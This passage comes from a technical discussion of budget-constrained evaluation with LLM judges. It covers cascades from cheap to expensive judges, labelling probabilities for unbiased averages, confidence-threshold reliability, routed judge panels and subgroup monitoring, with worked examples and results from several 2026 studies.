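Brawand and colleagues warn that poor difficulty estimates could bias the overall average and mask problems in subgroups of patients. Their own proof rules out the bias, but an accurate average can still hide a failure in a small group, even if the estimates were right when the evaluator made them.

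Suppose 500 of the easy items in the running example come from one clinic. With correct routing, each has a 0.034 probability of getting a human label, so the clinic gets about 17 labels. The clinic then changes its record format, and the cheap judge's error rate there rises from 1% to 20%. The formula applied to these 500 items alone still gives an unbiased estimate, but its 90% interval widens from about ± 5 points to ± 18. The wider interval is also uncertain, because humans see only three or four of the judge's 100 errors.

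If the evaluator needs a separate estimate for the clinic, the labelling rule has to account for that. Raising the clinic's labelling probability to 0.11 would require about 39 more labels and narrow its interval to ± 10. Brawand and colleagues recommend checking the difficulty estimates separately for each subgroup before relying on the intervals for safety-critical decisions.

Monitoring for changes also works better by subgroup. In Li's experiments, quality fell mildly in one topic, on a measure where the cheap judge couldn't detect the decline. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the strong judge checked 30% of items, but separate monitors for each topic did at the same checking rates.

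## Should the cheap judge's own answer decide whether to pay for more?

AM-PPI chooses an item's judges and labelling probability from features known before any judge runs. In a *cascade*, the cheap judge scores every item first, and the evaluator pays for a stronger judge only where the first answer looks unreliable. The cheap judge's answer and confidence are often more informative about an item than simple features such as its length, so reading them first can narrow the interval. The average stays unbiased as long as a random share of the confident answers also gets human labels.

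### Reading the answer before the draw

The labelling probability π may depend on the cheap judge's score. The judge's errors still cancel as long as π is known and positive and the draw doesn't depend on the unseen label. The evaluator may also use the first score to decide whether to buy a second, provided both are fixed before the draw. ASI does something similar for pass/fail labels, computing π from the model's own probability of a pass.

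AM-PPI's optimality theorem compares only policies that choose judges and labelling probabilities from features known beforehand, so a policy that also uses the cheap judge's answer can do better. The routing rule needs only a small change. Once the evaluator has paid for the cheap score, keeping it is worth (1 − π)², and replacing it with the expensive judge's score is worth (1 − π)² at the new π, minus the expensive judge's price. The difficulty estimates behind both probabilities now include the cheap answer as a feature, and the burn-in set already contains that answer.

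Suppose the evaluator in the running example can't tell easy items from hard ones, but the cheap judge labels each of its answers "sure" or "unsure". It labels its answers "sure" on all the easy items and half the hard ones.

| Cheap judge's answer | Items | Cheap judge's errors | Expensive judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 8,500 | 145 (1.7%) | 1.5% |
| Unsure | 1,500 | 675 (45%) | 4% |

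The unsure items go to the expensive judge. From a budget of 600, the cheap judge takes 10 and the expensive judge 75, which leaves 515 labels. The average typical residual is

0.85 × √0.0171 + 0.15 × √0.04 = 0.141,

and the 90% interval is

1.645 × √((0.25 − 0.0205 + 0.141²/0.0515) / 10,000) = ± 1.29 points.

AM-PPI reaches the same width only if the evaluator knows exactly which items are hard. Without that knowledge, it can't get much narrower than ± 1.9, and MultiPPI gives ± 1.41. An evaluator who knows which items are hard and also uses the cheap judge's confidence gets ± 1.25, so confidence adds little once the features are good.

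Running the cheap judge on every item adds little cost here because the expensive judge costs fifty times as much. If the two judges cost about the same, the evaluator would often pay for two scores and use only one, so routing on features would be better.

### Verdicts, scores and averages

Evaluators use judges for at least three purposes: to get a correct verdict on each item, an accurate score for each item, or an accurate average. Most cascades are designed to get correct verdicts. Every remaining error then counts, and a human label corrects only one item, so the money should go to the verdicts most likely to be wrong. When the goal is an average, wrong passes and wrong fails offset each other, and a label on one randomly chosen item represents many similar items.

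The two goals lead to very different spending. In the example above, the square-root rule gives a labelling probability of 0.048 for answers the cheap judge was sure of and 0.073 for those passed to the expensive judge. About 405 of the 515 labels go to answers the cheap judge was sure of, whereas a cascade built for correct verdicts would spend no labels on those answers.

If the evaluator follows the verdict cascade and spends all 515 labels on the unsure items, the 145 errors among the sure answers stay in the data. If all 145 are wrong passes, the average is 1.45 points too high while the interval has shrunk to ± 0.84, so a nominal 90% interval contains the true average only about 12% of the time. Buying more labels for unsure items would narrow the interval further without correcting this bias.

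A judge can be more accurate on individual answers and still give a less accurate pass rate. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave two judges 3,000 answers from the HaluEval benchmark, half labelled correct and half labelled as hallucinations. GPT-6 was right on 88.4% of them and a much cheaper judge, JEV, on 87.3%. But GPT-6 accepted 97.1% of the correct answers and 20.4% of the hallucinated ones, for a pass rate of 58.8%. JEV's pass rate was 57.2%, closer to the 50% in the labels. Part of the excess reflects bad labels. In a subset that a human checked, the evidence didn't support the labels for 24 of the 26 answers that both judges got "wrong".

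### How much a cascade saves

JEV, a commercial product from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 at low reasoning effort. In the cascade that Li and colleagues tested, JEV compared two responses in both orders and averaged its probabilities. If the larger probability reached a threshold, the cascade kept JEV's verdict. Otherwise, it used GPT-6's verdict.

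A threshold of 0.9 was chosen using 96 pairs and fixed before the results for 1,610 other pairs were examined. A later live test used two new sets of pairs, each with its own threshold based on 100 labelled pairs.

| Test | Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
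| Live test | 570 | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade roughly matched GPT-6's accuracy in all three tests. It saved the most money on RewardBench, which mainly tests ordinary preferences, and the least where JEV was weak. This is because a cascade saves money only on the verdicts it can leave to the cheap judge. OpenAI, which makes GPT-6, provided API credits for the study.

The right threshold depends on the task and on the stronger judge. The selection procedure took the cheapest threshold whose estimated loss was at most two points. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-6, the same procedure chose 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. In repeated simulations, the actual loss exceeded two points 40 to 50% of the time, however many labels were available. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss (a one-sided 95% confidence bound) to stay within two points reduced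 this to about 5% with 96 labels.

JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong response was more elaborately written. When its confidence was at least 0.9, its error rate was 7.9% on these pairs, against 1.5% on pairs where the better response was more elaborate. On general responses with no reference text to check against, JEV's confidence didn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones at all. JEV and two GPT models were barely better than chance there, yet their average confidence was above 0.9, so a cascade would accept most of those verdicts.

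### When the stronger judge makes the same mistakes

Escalating an item helps only if the second judge gets it right. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how often that happens in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using 5,003 human-rated judgments from nine datasets, which included chemistry answers, learners' essays and dialogues. They compared JEV and a similar product, Perplexity's Decider, with three low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They report no incentives from TypeSafe, Perplexity or their competitors.

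On JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets with graded scales, the three language models gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 242 of 252 cases (96%). If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched. For the Decider's most confident errors, 87% matched, compared with 48% expected under independence.

Cascades therefore saved money but added little accuracy. On seven of the nine datasets, a cascade starting with JEV matched the best language model for less than half its cost. With a low-priced model as the fallback, no such cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Taking a majority or median of several judges' verdicts didn't reliably beat the best of those judges.

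Some of these shared errors may be noise in the human ratings. Among items that several people rated, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. Results were much better on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. This may be because JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, or because GPT-6 is stronger than any fallback that Rao and Callison-Burch tried. Neither study separates the two explanations.

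When estimating an average, the expensive judge is a poor use of money if it shares the cheap judge's errors, because its residuals are then the same. The evaluator can check this on the burn-in set by comparing both judges' residuals on the items where the cheap judge is confident. If the residuals are equally large, the money is better spent on human labels.

### Cascades with an agreement target

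Some cascades come with a guarantee about the verdicts they accept. The method of Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, applies when a judge must pick the best of several responses. With many candidates, a judge's confidence in its first choice becomes a poor guide to whether people would agree. The method therefore works in two steps:

1. It draws up a shortlist that contains the human favourite with at least 90% probability.
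2. It accepts the judge's choice from the shortlist only if the judge prefers it by a clear enough margin. Labelled data determine the margin, so that at most 10% of accepted choices are wrong when the favourite is on the shortlist.

Together these give a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement with people among accepted choices. If a judge's margin is too small, the item moves to the next judge, or stays undecided if no judges are left.

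In one test with ten candidate summaries per item, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, picked the human favourite 58% of the time on its own. A cascade from Llama 8B to Llama 70B to GPT-OSS-120B, with the shortlist, accepted 81% of the items and met the target in 94% of 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. Without the shortlist, the same cascade accepted 63% and met the target in 68% of splits. Each split used about 1,500 labelled items for calibration, far more than the budget in the running example.

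The three models decided about 26%, 32% and 23% of all items, and 19% stayed undecided. The paper reports that the largest model runs on fewer than 30% of items, but that figure counts only the items the model decides. The model also runs on the undecided items, which brings its total to about 42%.

The guarantee assumes that new items resemble the calibration items and that the shortlist is no less reliable when the margin is large. It limits how many accepted choices are wrong but not the direction of the errors. If the evaluator is measuring how often one system's summary is the best, nearly a fifth of the accepted choices could be wrong in that system's favour. The undecided items are also probably unusual, so leaving them out would shift the average further. Human labels on random samples of both the accepted and the undecided items would correct both problems.

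### When to call a whole panel

A cascade calls its judges in a fixed order, although a judge that is weak overall may be the best one for some kinds of item. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* compares a confidence cascade with its own method, which adds a judge only if that judge reduces error on held-out labels, and can add it for all items or for one recognisable group. A third option calls every judge and fits a model to combine their answers. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted labels on test items, averaged over ten random splits, with the average cost in brackets. One language-model call costs 1.

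| Benchmark | Confidence cascade | Routed panel | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (preferences, partly adversarial) | 0.211 (2.5) | 0.188 (3.5) | 0.180 (7) |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 0.121 (1.4) | 0.109 (2.3) | 0.107 (7) |
| RewardBench (preferences) | 0.031 (1.0) | 0.029 (1.8) | 0.020 (7) |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.066 (1.7) | 0.068 (1.7) | 0.054 (5) |

Specialists were most useful on LLMBar and JailbreakBench, where the routed panel came close to the full panel at half the cost or less. The full panel was clearly more accurate on RewardBench and MATH-500, so it is worth considering if judge calls are cheap. On the Chatbot Arena and summary benchmarks, the method stopped after one judge, which did better on both than a simple panel of all seven.

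The choice of specialists was unstable. Even the most frequent pairings of a judge with a group of LLMBar items appeared in only five or six of the ten splits. Requiring a larger improvement before adding a judge reduced the cost on LLMBar from 3.5 to 2.0 and the error from 0.188 to 0.183, so the default setting had probably added some judges by chance. The researchers also tested four exact copies of one judge. The routed panel ignored them, but a panel that weighted judges by their estimated reliability became much less accurate because the copies outvoted the other judges.

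### An accurate score for each item

Ranking individual responses requires an accurate score for each one. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* derives a simple rule for this goal. It assumes that each query returns the item's true score plus random noise that averages zero, and that repeated queries are independent. If a judge charges c per query and its noise on an item has variance σ², spending an amount b on the item buys b/c queries. Their average has variance

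σ² / (b/c) = cσ² / b.

The best judge for the item is therefore the one with the lowest price times variance, cσ², whatever the budget, and splitting the money between judges can't improve on it. To minimise the total squared error over all items, the evaluator should spend on each item in proportion to √(cσ²) for its chosen judge. To minimise the error on the worst item, the evaluator should instead spend in proportion to cσ².

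Applied to the hard items in the running example, this rule gives the opposite answer to AM-PPI. If the residuals were pure noise, the products would be

- cheap judge: 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025
- expensive judge: 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002

The cheap judge wins by a factor of eight. Fifty cheap queries cost as much as one expensive query, and averaging them would reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0.005, well below the expensive judge's 0.04. AM-PPI, which queries each judge only once, sends the same items to the expensive judge. When labels are rare, its rule amounts to choosing the judge with the lowest

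price + 2 × typical residual / m,

with prices in units of one label. The choice depends on the budget through m, whereas the judge with the lowest price times variance is the same at every budget.

The assumption that judges are unbiased also removes the need for human labels, because if every judge's average score equals the true score, averaging enough repeated queries will reveal it. But repetition can't remove errors that a judge makes every time, and the paper acknowledges that when every judge has some remaining bias, judge scores can't identify the true score without further information. The paper also notes that a model set to answer deterministically gives nearly identical answers each time, which leaves little noise to average out.

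The algorithm first queries every judge about every item several times to estimate the noise levels. It adds a safety margin to each estimated standard deviation, because a few identical answers could otherwise make a judge look noiseless. This initial phase is expensive. The main simulation had 1,000 items and ten judges, with an average price of about 1 per query. Its smallest budget was 10 million, enough for roughly 10,000 queries per item.

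The test on real judges used much smaller budgets, but it provides little evidence about agreement with humans because it kept only items on which three language models had the same most frequent score, and treated that score as the truth. All three judges had the same price, so the rule simply chose the least noisy one. The error still levelled off above zero as the budget grew, possibly because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus score. Querying a judge repeatedly can still help to estimate an average if part of the judge's residual is noise, because averaging its scores gives a better prediction to correct with human labels.

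### How much confidence misses

A perfect router would escalate exactly the items that the stronger judge gets right and the cheap one gets wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, 60 of the full set of 350 JudgeBench pairs (17%) met this condition. Escalating only those would have given 95.7% accuracy, above GPT-6's 93.1%. With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade escalated 65% of the pairs and scored slightly below GPT-6.

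Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, measured the same gap at a fixed rate of escalation. Small models answered multiple-choice questions in four languages, and the half with the least confident answers went to a larger model from the same family. On reading comprehension with Qwen3 models, accuracy was 61.6% with random routing, 66.3% with routing by confidence and 79.4% with perfect routing. Routing by confidence thus achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random routing.

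| Task | Share of the possible gain, across three model families |
|---|---|
| Topic classification | 13 to 43% |
| Reading comprehension | 6 to 26% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −8 to 8% |

On the knowledge and reasoning questions, even when the small models were in their most confident fifth of answers, they were wrong 63 to 86% of the time. These models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters and answered questions rather than judging outputs, so the percentages may not apply to current judges. Perfect routing is also an unattainable standard, because it requires knowing the right answers beforehand.

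A single confidence threshold can also send questions from some groups to the larger model more often than questions from others. In one case, the share sent differed by 30 percentage points between languages. Sending the same share from each language changed overall accuracy by less than one point. An evaluator who wants separate averages for several groups could set a threshold for each group.

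The quality of the signal also matters a great deal when estimating an average. In the running example, the cheap judge is unsure on 15% of items, and those items contain 82% of its errors. JEV's escalated pairs on RewardBench also contained 82% of its errors, but they made up a quarter of the pairs. If the 1,500 unsure answers in the example contained only half of the errors, the cascade's interval would widen from ± 1.29 to about ± 1.74. Running the expensive judge alone on a random subset of items (± 1.64) or using MultiPPI (± 1.41) would then give a narrower interval.
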